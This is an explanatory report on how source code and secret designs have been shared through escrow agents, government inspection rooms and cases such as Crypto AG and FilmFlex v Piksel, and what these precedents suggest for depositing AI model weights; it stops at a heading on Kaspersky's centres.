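# Precedents for sharing proprietary source code and secret designs with governments and large customers, and what they imply for AI model weights

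## What is shared, who asks for it, and why owners hesitate

Most software companies sell the use of their programs and keep the design to themselves. A bank that buys an accounting program can run it, but the vendor keeps the source code, the text its programmers wrote. Makers of cipher machines and weapons guard their designs similarly. But for decades some owners have let particular outsiders see or hold their source code or designs, such as a government that feared a hidden function or a customer whose business would stop without the program. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have to decide whether and how to place their model weights, the files that make up a working AI model, with outside parties. The older arrangements are the closest thing to a record of how such sharing turns out.

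### Code, binaries, builds and weights

Source code is the human-readable text of a program. A line in a login system might read "if failed_attempts >= 3, lock the account". Anyone with a little training can see what that line does and whether the next line exempts a particular user name.

A processor cannot run this text directly, so a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine-readable version that people install and run. On an ordinary PC processor, the comparison with three can become the bytes 83 F8 03. Specialists can work backwards from the bytes to something like the original, but this is slow, and the names and comments that explained the programmer's intent are usually missing. Vendors therefore ship binaries to every customer but restrict access to the source.

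The build is the process that turns source code into a binary. It gathers the source files, adds ready-made components from elsewhere, applies a set of options and runs the compiler. A single option may determine whether the same source produces a test version with a login for engineers or a version without one. So a person who has read every line of the source still does not know what is running on a machine, unless someone can prove that the installed binary came from that source. Such a proof is called binary equivalence.

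An AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights. A toy model might estimate the price of a flat as 3,000 times its floor area plus 20,000 times its number of rooms. The 3,000 and the 20,000 are its weights, and they were set by training, which automatically adjusts them to fit past sales, rather than by a programmer. A large language model has billions of weights or more, stored in a file that a small amount of ordinary software loads and runs. Each weight in the toy model has an obvious meaning, but an inspector who opens a large model's file will not find a number that corresponds to "lock the account after three attempts". Weights that the developer does not publish are called closed weights, and most customers use closed models over a network without receiving the file.

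Weights therefore don't fit neatly into the older categories of source code and binary. They resemble a binary because they run more or less as they are and an inspector learns little from reading them. But owners guard them as vendors guard source code, because the file contains the result of the expensive part of the work and anyone who has it can train it further into something new.

### Why outsiders ask

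Suspicion is the most familiar reason for requesting access. A buyer wants to know whether a product does anything the seller has not mentioned, or has flaws the seller has missed.

Other buyers worry about the vendor's survival. If the firm behind a hospital's booking system goes bankrupt, the hospital needs the source code to hire someone else to repair the system properly. Some customers want to adapt the product to equipment that the vendor does not support. A defence ministry that relies on a foreign supplier may want to be able to maintain its systems during a dispute with the supplier's government. In a lawsuit over copied code, the accuser can hardly prove the copying without seeing the other side's source code.

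These purposes require different kinds of access, and disputes often start because the requester asks for more than its purpose requires. Checking for hidden functions requires reading each new version of the code, but not keeping a copy. Protecting a customer against the vendor's bankruptcy requires a complete copy from which someone can build the software, though nobody needs to open it while the vendor is solvent.

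A dispute in India concerned the first kind of request. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the government was considering new security rules for smartphones. According to Millennium Post's *India plans smartphone rules requiring source code sharing* (2026), which draws on the Reuters report, one of the 83 proposed standards would have phone makers give source code to government-designated laboratories. The code would be "analysed and possibly tested" there, partly to verify the makers' claims about their phones. The government's stated aim was to protect users' data amid rising online fraud. According to The Star's *India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul* (2026), the makers replied that the package had no global precedent.

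What India proposed is still in dispute. The IT ministry denied that it meant to force makers to share source code, in a statement quoted in Bhushan's *India's Digital Shield*, but Business Recorder observed that the denial did not address the documents Reuters had cited. According to an article on a LexisNexis (2026) page, the industry body MAIT said that an official memorandum had removed the source-code wording from the 2023 standard in June 2025. If so, the most contentious clause had lapsed months before the story broke. The makers may be right that there is no precedent for phones, but there are many for operating systems, telecoms equipment and cipher machines.

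### Crypto AG

The Crypto AG case best explains why buyers are suspicious. Crypto AG was a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, among them Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American military governments. From 1970, the CIA and the BND, the West German intelligence service, secretly owned it. The Washington Post reported this in February 2020, in an investigation that the Daily Herald ran as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. The investigation relies heavily on internal histories that the two services wrote about their own success, so the boasts warrant some caution, but the basic facts are solid. The GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, examined the CIA history for its report *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). It found no reason to doubt that the document was authentic, although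 it found errors in its statements about Switzerland.

American influence began before the purchase. Boris Hagelin, the founder, agreed in 1951 to sell his most advanced machines only to countries the United States approved. In 1967 the firm released an electronic model, the H-460, whose inner workings came entirely from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service. The CIA and the BND then bought the company for about $5.75 million. In 1993 the CIA agreed to buy out the Germans for $17 million. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates the CIA's sole ownership from June 1994. The CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018.

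The rigging was hard to detect because it involved no secret switch or extra function. An electronic cipher machine of this type mixes the message with a long stream of characters that should look random. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, saw that a clever designer could make the stream appear endless while it repeated at intervals short enough for the agency's computers to exploit. According to the BND, the partners later required rigged algorithms to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and to look like an honest mistake if anyone found the weakness.

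People who could see the design noticed its weakness. Two of the company's engineers, Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch, went through the internal operations of one model step by step and became convinced that they could break it by comparing just 100 characters of enciphered text with the original message. Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, had apparently fixed the weakness in machines used by Syria, a customer. The NSA complained that Syrian traffic had become unreadable, and the chief executive fired Frutiger in 1977.

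Buyers were in a weaker position. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina became convinced that its Crypto equipment was compromised. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a respected mathematician who was secretly working with the intelligence services, to Buenos Aires. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying. Their suspicion was correct, but they seem to have had little basis for disputing what the seller's expert told them.

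Inspecting the design might not have protected every customer, because the company made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest. A buyer who inspected the secure version and received the rigged one would have been no safer. This is an older form of the binary equivalence problem.

Switzerland offers the closest thing to a test of whether inspection works. The GPDel assumes that Crypto AG never supplied weak devices to the Swiss authorities, and stresses that those authorities could check the machines and even influence their design. It holds that this is possible only with suppliers who develop and manufacture in Switzerland. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English account of the committee's findings, includes details that seem to weaken that inference. Swiss foreign intelligence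 had known since 1993 that the firm exported weak devices, and had collected technical information on how they worked. This information could also help identify weak methods in machines that Swiss customers had bought, and few other buyers' inspectors probably had anything like it. A second Swiss manufacturer, which the Swiss broadcaster SRF later named as Omnisec, did sell insecure equipment to the federal government, so buying from a domestic supplier evidently did not guarantee security.

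### What the owner stands to lose

Owners' first worry is that someone will copy what they share. Copying a source-code archive or a weights file takes almost no effort and leaves the original in place, so the owner may never learn of it. A rival who gets a copy can skip years of work.

An owner also has reason to fear an honest, competent reviewer, because a person who looks for flaws will find some, and how they are used depends on whom that person works for. Swiss intelligence used its knowledge of Crypto AG's weak ciphers both to help protect Swiss users and to decrypt foreign communications. The committee found the decryption lawful and valuable to the country. A government laboratory that examines a phone's software could also use the flaws it finds either to protect users or to spy, and the phone's maker cannot ensure on its own that the laboratory chooses to protect them.

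An owner who shares a design with one government should also consider that that government's allies may obtain the design. Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France cooperated from 1976 in a secret alliance called Maximator. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG*, the members exchanged the algorithms in Crypto AG's weakened machines so that each could read diplomatic traffic.

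In the Indian dispute, MAIT told the ministry that source-code review was impossible "due to secrecy and privacy". Apple had earlier declined a Chinese request, made between 2014 and 2016, for its source code.

Trade-secret law gives owners another reason for care. Under section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021), almost any kind of business or technical information, including "programs, or codes", can be a trade secret, but only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because it is not generally known. The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, an archived manual for prosecutors, calls the definition very broad. The statute does not mention model weights, but a file of them would seem to fit its wording. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined* gives juries a three-part test: the information is actually secret,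 the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the secrecy gives it value.

The owner's measures need only be reasonable, so showing the material to someone does not by itself forfeit protection. A vendor has a good argument that its measures were reasonable if it lets a ministry's engineers read code in a locked room, under a signed confidentiality agreement and with a log of who entered, but a poor one if it emails the archive to any large customer who asks. Many of the controls on shared code both hinder copying and provide evidence for a later lawsuit.

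The requirement of actual secrecy is stricter, because material that becomes generally known no longer qualifies as a trade secret, however careful the owner was. The owner can still sue whoever leaked it, but a judgment does not make the code secret again.

### Four grants and five questions

People speak loosely of "sharing" code or weights, and the word covers at least four different grants.

An owner can let an outsider read the material without taking it away, usually in a controlled facility known as an inspection room. The outsider still leaves with notes and whatever they remember. Microsoft has run a programme of this kind for governments.

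An owner can let an outsider hold the material under seal. In escrow, a neutral agent stores the source code and gives it to the customer only if agreed events occur, such as the vendor's insolvency. The agent may have every file the vendor has but no right to use them.

A third grant is permission to run the product. It is by far the most common, since every buyer of ordinary software receives it along with a binary. For AI models, it usually means sending queries over a network. Some developers now also place closed models on customers' premises, where the customer runs the model, weights included, on a machine it physically controls.

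Finally, an owner can give a full copy, with the right to study, change and rebuild it. After that the owner depends on the recipient's promises and on the courts.

The grants do not form a neat scale from less to more. An escrow agent with a complete archive may pose less risk than a reader with a good memory, and a customer who may only run a program can sometimes extract more from it than the contract intended. To compare arrangements, it helps to put the same five questions to each:

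1. What leaves the owner: the source code, a binary, the weights, or only answers to queries?
2. Who holds it? This party is the custodian, meaning whoever physically or technically has the material in its hands.
3. What may the holder do with it: read, test, run, change, copy, pass on?
4. How does anyone check that the holder complies?
5. What happens at the end of the arrangement, or when someone breaks the rules?

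Together the answers make up the custody terms, the rules on who may hold, use, copy, pass on and return the material. The Indian proposal shows how incomplete these terms can be. Millennium Post reports that the makers would give source code to designated laboratories, which could analyse and perhaps test it. Its account does not cover the fourth and fifth questions, which are who would inspect the laboratories and whether they would have to return or destroy the code once a phone had passed.

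## Escrow: depositing source code with a neutral agent

Escrow contracts have to settle in advance the kind of question the Indian proposal left open, because both sides know they will need the contract only if something goes wrong. The customer has only the binary until an agreed event occurs and the neutral agent releases the source code.

In Britain, the escrow business began at the National Computing Centre (NCC), a not-for-profit body founded in 1966. According to NIPC Law's *An Escrow Case at Last* (2015), written by a barrister who did a lot of work for the centre, NCC's in-house lawyer John Morris saw the demand and persuaded the centre to offer one of the country's first escrow services. Escrow became the centre's main source of revenue, and in 1999 it moved the service into a separate company, NCC Group.

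### From deposit to release

In an escrow for one customer, the vendor, the customer and the agent normally all sign a contract. If many customers use the same product, the vendor and the agent can sign alone and add customers to a register. EscrowTech's *Software Escrow Definition & Types Of Escrow*, an agent's guide to its own services, describes a minimal version for cheap, widely sold programs, in which the vendor just sends the agent a list of customers. Customers on that list have no contract with the agent, and the vendor can leave them off the next list.

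The deposit has to contain the source code and should include whatever else an engineer would need to build the program, such as documentation, build instructions and special tools. Under NCC's standard agreements, the vendor has 30 days to deliver the deposit, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. EscrowTech has the vendor sign an inventory and then confirms receipt to the vendor and the customer. Vendors typically send updates every quarter. If they forget, the customer can end up running a newer version than the one the agent holds.

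When the customer believes a release condition has occurred, it writes to the agent, which notifies the vendor. The vendor has a fixed period to object, two weeks in EscrowTech's example. If it doesn't object, the agent releases the deposit; otherwise the agent keeps it until an arbitrator, or whoever else the contract names, decides. Contreras (2022), in *Advanced Licensing Topics*, observes that agents are risk-averse and that any objection will usually block a release until a court orders it, and he asks his students whether this defeats the purpose of escrow.

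It may well do so for a customer whose payment system has just broken. EscrowTech therefore also offers a "mandatory release", in which the customer gets the deposit as soon as it states in writing that the release condition has occurred, and any dispute is settled afterwards. If the customer is wrong, it must return the material and pay the vendor's damages and legal costs. By then its engineers may have read the code, so vendors are presumably reluctant to agree to this.

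The agent keeps the code sealed until release, when the customer gets something close to a full copy but not ownership. The contract normally lets the customer use the code to maintain the program for its own business, requires it to keep the code confidential and may allow it to bring in contractors. A clause that Heather Meeker drafted to favour vendors, in a practitioner's guide that Contreras excerpts, permits only maintaining the program and correcting errors.

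### Which events release the code

The parties argue most about the release conditions. Lists differ, but these are common:

- **The vendor goes into liquidation or stops trading.** Vendors seldom object to this one.
- **The vendor files for reorganisation**, in which a court shields it from creditors while it keeps operating. Vendors reply that they will probably go on supporting the product.
- **The vendor neglects maintenance and fails to put things right after a warning.** A neglected program can hurt a customer as much as a bankrupt supplier can. Vendors fear that, if the maintenance terms are vague or strict, a quarrel over a late bug fix will turn into a claim to the source code.
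- **Another company takes control of the vendor.** Meeker calls this a "poison pill", because anyone who buys the vendor would trigger the release of its secrets.
- **The vendor sells the product to a company that does not take on the escrow agreement.**

The law firm Morgan Lewis adds release conditions that depend on the deal. For example, a customer who relies on a program to comply with changing laws may want the code if the vendor stops updating the program for new rules.

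In *FilmFlex v Piksel*, which the English High Court decided in February 2015, the main contract and the escrow agreement listed different events that would release the source code. FilmFlex streamed films to the customers of Virgin Media and others over a platform that Piksel had built for it, and had paid Piksel more than £7 million. The main contract's list included the appointment of another contractor to work on the platform. The separate escrow agreement used NCC's standard form, which covered insolvency and a few similar events but not a change of contractor. In November 2014 FilmFlex hired another developer and asked for the code. Piksel refused, arguing that the later escrow agreement had replaced the main contract's list.

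The judge, Rose (2015), disagreed. FilmFlex could not demand the deposit from NCC on its own, because none of the events listed in NCC's form had occurred. But the vendor and the customer could always instruct NCC jointly, and the main contract obliged Piksel to do so. She thought that if the two documents did conflict, terms the parties had chosen themselves should outweigh a printed form. The form still contained clauses for vendors who were individuals or partnerships, and it included Piksel's untrue warranty that it owned all the rights in the material.

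Piksel also argued that a clause giving FilmFlex "access" to the source code only let FilmFlex look at it. According to NIPC Law, Rose preferred FilmFlex's comparison with a hotel swimming pool, where access means that a guest may swim and not merely walk to the edge. She held that FilmFlex should get a copy it could keep, change and pass to a third party. She answered the objection that this would hand a valuable asset to a potential competitor by saying that Piksel still owned the copyright in its software and could enforce it.

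The customer wanted a different supplier, though its vendor was not bankrupt. Even with an expedited trial, the customer waited about 14 weeks from hiring the new supplier to the judgment.

Such cases are rare, as Fieldfisher's *Source code escrow does it work* also notes, and well-documented releases without a lawsuit are hard to find too. Escrow contracts are private, and a customer has little reason to publicize its supplier's collapse. Agents instead offer stories like the one in Codekeeper's *Protecting AI with software escrow*, where a bank obtains its fraud-detection system after a competitor buys the vendor and announces plans to shut the system down. Codekeeper, which sells escrow services, names neither the bank nor the vendor, so outsiders cannot check the story.

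### When the vendor goes bankrupt

Customers who ask for escrow are usually thinking of the vendor's bankruptcy. For a few years in the United States, that was also when a licence was least dependable.

A company that files for bankruptcy there can reject its executory contracts, in which both sides still have substantial duties to perform. In 1985 a federal appeals court applied this rule to a technology licence. Richmond Metal Finishers had licensed a metal-coating process to Lubrizol and filed for reorganisation a year later. It wanted to get out of the licence so that it could sell or license the process at a better price. The court allowed this because both companies still had duties under the licence. Richmond had to defend Lubrizol in patent suits, for instance, and Lubrizol had to account for and pay royalties. Contreras notes that Lubrizol had already paid a significant amount for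 the licence it lost.

By the same logic, a bankrupt software vendor could have cancelled its customers' licences. A customer might then have held the complete source code without any right to use it.

Technology firms protested, and in 1988 Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. A licensee whose licensor rejects the contract can keep its rights to the intellectual property as they stood just before the bankruptcy case began, as long as it keeps paying royalties. The bankrupt's estate must not interfere with any right under the contract to obtain the material "from another entity", which seems to describe an escrow agent. The licensee still needs the source code because it cannot force the vendor to keep fixing bugs. In 2019 the Supreme Court undercut the Lubrizol reasoning more generally, holding in a trademark case that rejecting a contract is a breach and does not undo a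 licence the debtor has already granted.

The protection a customer gets from section 365(n) depends on how the contract words the licence. The section preserves only rights that existed before the bankruptcy filing, and the law firm Finnegan warns that "you cannot retain rights you never had". If the contract says the vendor "shall grant" a source-code licence when a release occurs, the customer may have had only a promise on the day of the filing. Lawyers therefore write that the vendor "hereby grants" the licence, and that the customer may use it only after a release.

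Customers have also run into trouble over the duty to keep paying. In a 1994 case about a French fry vending machine, an appeals court held that fixed licence fees count as royalties even if the contract calls them something else. In a second note on escrow clauses, Morgan Lewis advises customers to have maintenance fees listed separately from licence fees, because otherwise they risk paying in full for support that nobody provides.

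A release condition that rests on bankruptcy alone is open to another challenge. Section 365(e)(1) forbids anyone to terminate or modify an executory contract, or any right under it, solely because the other side is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. Contreras discusses this mainly as a bar on termination clauses. A release clause doesn't terminate anything, but a trustee, who manages the bankrupt company's property, could argue that it changes the parties' rights solely because of the filing. The trustee could also argue that a filing blocks most attempts to take the debtor's property without the court's permission. The customer would answer that section 365(n) specifically protects its right to collect the material from someone else. That seems the better argument, but making it takes time the customer may not have. The contract is safer if it also requires release of the code when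 the vendor stops supporting the product, whatever the vendor's finances.

### Testing the deposit

Even when an escrow agent releases source code to a customer, the customer may not be able to use it. Meeker complained in 2018 that vendors often fail to update their deposits, that source code is often poorly documented, and that an escrow can hardly capture the computing environment around a program. She found that escrows had become much rarer, partly because of these problems and partly because vendors now run so much software on their own servers, where a deposit of code captures little of the service.

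Agents sell tests to address some of these problems. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* lists the following levels:

| Test | What the agent does | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Checks that the files open, and looks for viruses and forgotten passwords | Free |
| File listing | Lists every file with its size, type and a digital fingerprint | $295, or $595 a year |
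| Deposit analysis | Has an engineer review the documentation, the source code and components from other suppliers | $1,095 |
| Build | Builds the program from the deposit, using the vendor's instructions | From $2,995 |
| Binary comparison | Builds the program and compares it with the one the customer runs | No list price |
| Test plan | Sets up a production environment and runs the customer's own tests | By quotation |

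The cheap tests catch damaged files but reveal little about whether the program works. A file listing for last year's version looks much like this year's. Building the software shows that the archive contains a complete program, but only a comparison with the installed binary shows that it is the right one. EscrowTech runs technical tests only if the vendor and the customer both agree. Overly and Karlyn, in *Source code escrow agreements*, advise customers to require in the contract that the vendor pays if the deposit fails.

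It is unclear how often deposits fail. The firms best placed to know sell deposit testing, so any failure rate they published would also help them market it. EscrowTech describes the usual defects but gives no rate.

Suppose a bank uses a small vendor's program to handle mortgage applications, and has paid for escrow that includes only the free test. On 1 March the vendor goes into liquidation and dismisses its staff. The bank asks for the code to be released the same day, and the liquidator does not object. On 15 March the agent hands over the archive, and every file in it opens.

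The bank's contractors try to build the program and fail within minutes. The vendor's engineers had generated part of the code with an in-house tool, kept on a server that the liquidator has since switched off. The contractors spend three weeks writing a substitute. The program then starts, but it can't fetch credit reports, because only the vendor had the password for the credit bureau's system. The applicants' documents are stored in a cloud account in the vendor's name. The bureau will issue a new password after its own checks, but the bank will have to negotiate with the liquidator over the cloud account. In late April the bank still cannot process a mortgage, although it has had the source code and the right to use it since mid-March.

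A build test, costing about $3,000, would have exposed the missing tool while the vendor's engineers were still there to supply it. It probably wouldn't have exposed the missing passwords, because a program can build without them. Finding that gap requires setting up the whole service away from the vendor and using it.

Financial supervisors now ask whether a firm could carry on without its supplier, and treat escrow as one possible means. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, sets out its expectations in *Outsourcing and third party risk management*. It asks firms to "actively consider" temporary measures, such as escrow, that would keep a service going for a transitional period. It prescribes no particular way of leaving a failed supplier. But it expects firms to test their exit plans as far as possible, which the bank in the example had not done,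 although it had an escrow contract.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is less specific about methods. It requires financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions, and to allow for the supplier's failure, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Managing of ICT third-party risk (Art. 28-44)*. A supplementary regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1773 Article 10*, requires a documented and realistic exit plan for each contract, with periodic reviews and tests. DORA does not explicitly mention escrow. *DORA one year on*, by Escode, another escrow agent, acknowledges this and argues that the omission leaves European firms more exposed, though a firm with a second supplier ready to take over might reasonably disagree.

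### Depositing an AI model

With ordinary software, the source code lets a customer rebuild the program and change it. An AI model's weights are enough to run the model and change it somewhat through further training, but rebuilding it would take the training data and, for a large model, more computing power than most customers could pay for.

Escrow agents have begun to define what a deposit should cover. Escode's *What is software escrow* names the weights, the training schemas and the hyperparameters, which are the settings of the training process, such as how strongly each example changes the weights. A customer who had to restart a model without the vendor's help would need a longer list:

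- the weights, with any key needed to decrypt them;
- the exact version of the software that loads and runs them, including the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works on;
- the standing instructions, or prompts, that the vendor adds to each user's question, and the settings for the model's answers;
- a description of the processors, memory and drivers on which the model ran;
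- passwords and licences for any outside data or service it uses;
- a set of test questions with the original model's answers;
- for later changes, the training code, the hyperparameters and as much of the training data as the vendor may lawfully hand over.

The test questions replace a binary comparison. An engineer would load the model on fresh machines, ask it the questions and check whether its answers are close enough to the expected ones. Without the questions, the customer might have a model that runs but be unable to tell that a wrong setting had made it worse.

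Codekeeper already sells such a service, *AI escrow*, from $599 a month for one AI application, plus $499 to set up the agreement and $199 an hour to process a release. The $1,019-a-month plan also includes up to four test rebuilds a year. A plan from $1,799 also covers the failed supplier's hosting for an agreed period, so the system keeps running while engineers move it elsewhere.

Codekeeper's page lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini among the platforms for the "models" layer of a deposit. On the same page, the company says that a customer cannot deposit the weights of a model it accesses through a provider, but can deposit what it has built around the model, such as prompts, workflows and any further-trained versions it owns.

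Meeker had described much the same problem in ordinary software. A distributor who builds a product on another firm's code usually has no right to put that code in escrow for its own customers. A company that sells a claims-handling assistant built on another firm's closed model is in the same position. It can offer its customers an escrow agreement, but the deposit will lack the most important part, the model itself.

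Codekeeper's *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI* promotes escrow as protection against shutdowns like that of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Codekeeper itself says a customer's deposit could not have included the model's weights. The deposit could have helped the customer move its prompts and workflows to a different model, but the customer would have had to retest them all there.

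Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority gives off-the-shelf machine learning models as an example of arrangements that fall outside its definition of outsourcing. But if buying such a model is material to a bank, the regulator still expects controls as robust as those for an equally important outsourcing contract.

No developer of a leading closed model appears to have announced an agreement to deposit its weights for a customer's benefit. Pinsent Masons says Microsoft would not put its off-the-shelf software in escrow because the software has millions of users and the code is vital to the company's business. Developers of widely sold models could give the same reasons. The firm says vendors agree more readily when they have written software for a particular customer or stand to earn large fees from it. Model escrow is therefore most likely when a small vendor trains a model for one bank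 or ministry, which can insist on a deposit before it signs.

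## Inspection rooms run by the vendor: Microsoft's Government Security Program

Since 2003, Microsoft has let governments read the source code of its mass-market software, though it won't put that software in escrow. Under its Government Security Program, officials can search Windows, Office and other products for hidden functions and flaws, while the code stays on computers that Microsoft controls.

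### The offer of January 2003

Microsoft (2003) announced the programme on 14 January 2003. The company already had agreements with NATO and with Atlas, a Russian organisation that signed on the authority of the country's Federal Agency for Governmental Communication and Information. Atlas's director, Boris Girichev, said the lack of source code had made Russian authorities less willing to use Microsoft products. Access was free, and each government could decide whether to reveal that it had joined.

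Several governments were then considering Linux, an operating system whose source code anyone can read and change. ESJ's *Microsoft Opens Up Its Source Code* (2003) reported a widespread view that Microsoft wanted to slow Linux's spread. It also described a leaked Microsoft memo in which the top reasons for open-source software's appeal were that it was cheaper, avoided royalties to American companies and helped local industry compete with the United States. Being able to read Windows source code would not have helped with any of these, so Microsoft met only part of the demand.

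Microsoft excluded governments under US trade embargoes, which Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* listed as Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. It also considered each country's laws and attitudes about intellectual property. In an interview that Microsoft (2003) published on launch day, its chief technical officer, Craig Mundie, said about 60 countries qualified, including China, Brazil and India. They did not have to be Microsoft customers. Directions on Microsoft's *Government Access to Source Code Expanded* (2003) suggested that the intellectual property test would encourage governments to crack down on software piracy.

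Early participants could watch the code in a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs, but could not compile or change it. A note from Directions on Microsoft said participants had the right to modify security features, which contradicts ESJ and Route Fifty. A later note from the same firm, Helm (2004), *Office Source for Governments*, described the access as read-only, so the first note was probably wrong about this. The firm also said that officials had to travel to Microsoft's campus in Redmond, near Seattle, to see the most sensitive sections.

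### Conditions for joining

Microsoft's *Program Overview* sets four conditions for participation. A participant must be a legal entity of a national government or a recognised international organisation, and be able to sign on that government's behalf. It must comply with "permitted law enforcement activities", a phrase Microsoft does not explain. It must be able to protect intellectual property and confidential information adequately.

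A member agency can ask Microsoft to admit other agencies under its sponsorship, and then takes responsibility for their compliance with all the contractual terms. If a national cybersecurity agency sponsored the tax authority and a tax official leaked confidential material, Microsoft could hold the cybersecurity agency responsible, which gives sponsors a reason to be selective.

It is unclear what Microsoft could do to an agency that broke the rules. eWeek's *Microsoft Launches Government Security Program* reported at the launch that Microsoft had not disclosed the licence restrictions. Suing a foreign security agency would be slow and awkward, so Microsoft's most practical sanction is presumably to cut off access.

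### The web portal

Officials can do most of their reading at their own agency, through a website called Code Center Premium. According to Microsoft's *Online Access to Source Code*, they sign in with Entra ID, Microsoft's account system, and can browse and search the code of Windows, Office, SharePoint, Exchange and SQL Server. In the programme's early years they used a smart card to sign in. They might use the portal to find out how a feature works or to check whether a suspected vulnerability is real.

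The portal is read-only, and InternetNews' *Microsoft Shares Source Code With MVPs* explained that licensees read the code on the site without downloading it. Someone could still photograph the screen, but at 50 lines a screen, a product of 50 million lines would take a million photographs. Photography therefore threatens a particular secret algorithm more than Windows as a whole.

### The Transparency Centers

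Microsoft announced its inspection rooms, called Transparency Centers, in 2013, the year Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance made foreign governments doubt American software. The first opened in Redmond in 2014 and the second in Brussels in 2015. Microsoft added centers in Singapore, Beijing and Brasília in 2016.

Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* describes a private network with one server rack and eight client computers. Visitors get a search engine for source code and tools for reverse-engineering binaries, and they can bring their own tools if Microsoft approves them. They can also compile components, which the first participants could not do. A visit lasts between one day and two weeks, and Microsoft typically expects the agency to have studied the code in the portal first. Some agencies can question Microsoft's engineers during the visit.

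At Microsoft's center in Brasília, the viewing room had reinforced walls and electronics were banned, according to Fortune's *How Microsoft Is Trying to Calm Fears About Spy ‘Back Doors’* (2016), a Reuters report on the opening. The computers connected only to local servers, and Microsoft later deleted the copies of the code that visitors had inspected. In Brussels, officials could not use their own devices near the rooms, according to VRT NWS's *Microsoft opens first non-US centre in Brussels*.

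Microsoft therefore keeps custody of the source code throughout, which protects it against copying. Visitors can partly check binary equivalence by examining individual binaries and comparing them with the ones Microsoft ships, but the result holds only for those files.

### More agencies and fewer rooms

The programme grew quickly at first. Bekker (2004), in *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office*, counted about 30 signatories by September 2004, among them China, Taiwan, Russia and Australia. Microsoft's own figures show the later growth:

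| Date | Agencies | Governments and international organisations | Centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, at the Brussels opening | 42 | 23 | 2 |
| September 2016 | Almost 70 | Almost 40 | 3 announced |
| Later, before the count fell to four | Over 70 | Over 40 | 5 |
| February 2026 | Over 100 | Over 40 | 4 |

The 2015 figures come from Microsoft's post on the Brussels opening, the 2016 figures from its *New Beijing Transparency Center announced*, and the latest figures from its *Government Security Program*. The number of agencies has risen by almost half since 2016, but the number of governments and organisations has hardly changed, so much of the recent growth probably comes from more agencies joining from governments that already belonged.

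The Beijing room was controversial from the start. Fortune (2016) reported fears that China could use it to copy Microsoft's technology or improve its spying. In August 2025 Microsoft spokesman David Cuddy said that the company's centres in China had "long been retired" and that nobody had visited one since 2019. Claims Journal, which carried the Bloomberg report, called this the first confirmation of the closure. The confirmation came as Microsoft was restricting Chinese companies' early access to details of vulnerabilities, after investigating a possible leak.

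So officials used the Chinese rooms for about three years at most. Cuddy's reported remarks were about the rooms and don't show whether Chinese agencies can still read code through the portal.

### What two weeks in the room can establish

A team that filled all eight computers for ten eight-hour working days would have 640 hours of reading time. At one line a second without a break, which is much too fast to understand anything, it would get through about 2.3 million lines. The Reuters report on Brasília put the code for Microsoft's email and server products at as much as 50 million lines, so the team would have seen less than 5 per cent of it.

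A sensible team would instead pick a component where a flaw would do great damage, read it in the portal for months and use the visit for whatever the portal doesn't allow. Microsoft's examples of what visitors do include inspecting random number generators, which supply the unpredictable numbers that encryption needs. A predictable generator could weaken Windows much as the repeating stream weakened Crypto AG's machines. In two weeks, a few good cryptographers could plausibly study a generator, build the component and compare it with the shipped file.

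They could then say that this version of this component appears sound and that customers received it. That is useful, but Microsoft has claimed much more. Mark Estberg, who worked on the programme, told Reuters that "governments can verify for themselves that there are no back doors". A back door might be in a component the team never opened, or might look like an ordinary programming mistake. Reuters also found it unclear whether visitors in Brasília could run the deep analysis needed to uncover one.

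Updates are a further problem because a finding about one version may not hold for the next. Platformer's *A visit to TikTok's transparency center* quotes a critic, Kitchen, who argued that a few new lines in TikTok's code can introduce a critical vulnerability and that reviewers depend on the company to disclose every change. Microsoft's participants are better placed if they keep reading in the portal between visits, but they would still have to confirm that each update matches the source code.

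Cloud services are harder to inspect. The products Microsoft names for source-code review are all ones customers can install on their own computers. For its cloud services, it offers technical documentation, which excludes source code according to Microsoft's *Technical Data*. A government that wants more may need legal powers. According to Heise's *BSI sues Microsoft for release of information on security disaster*, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency used a statutory power to demand information after Microsoft delayed and failed to deliver it.

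No participating government appears to have published an account of what it found, which would be the best evidence that inspection works. The nearest thing is testimony to the US Senate by Richard Schaeffer of the NSA, who praised the security features of Windows 7. But in Datamation's report of the hearing, he describes the agency's long relationship with Microsoft, not the results of a source-code review. *No back door, Microsoft tells Parliament* (Delimiter, 2014) reports that Microsoft assured Australia's Parliament in January 2014 that its software contained no back door into the Parliament's systems. That assurance came from the vendor, even though Australia had by then belonged to the programme for more than nine years.

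This silence doesn't show that the reviews found nothing. InternetNews' *Microsoft to Open Windows Code to Foreign Governments* reported that participants had to sign strict confidentiality agreements. An agency that found a serious flaw would also have reasons to keep quiet at least until Microsoft fixed it, and might prefer to exploit it. When Britain joined in January 2003, Microsoft (2003) promised British agencies line-by-line inspection and asked in return only for an exchange of information "at the agencies' discretion", so they apparently had no duty to report what they found.

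### Kaspersky's centres and the American ban

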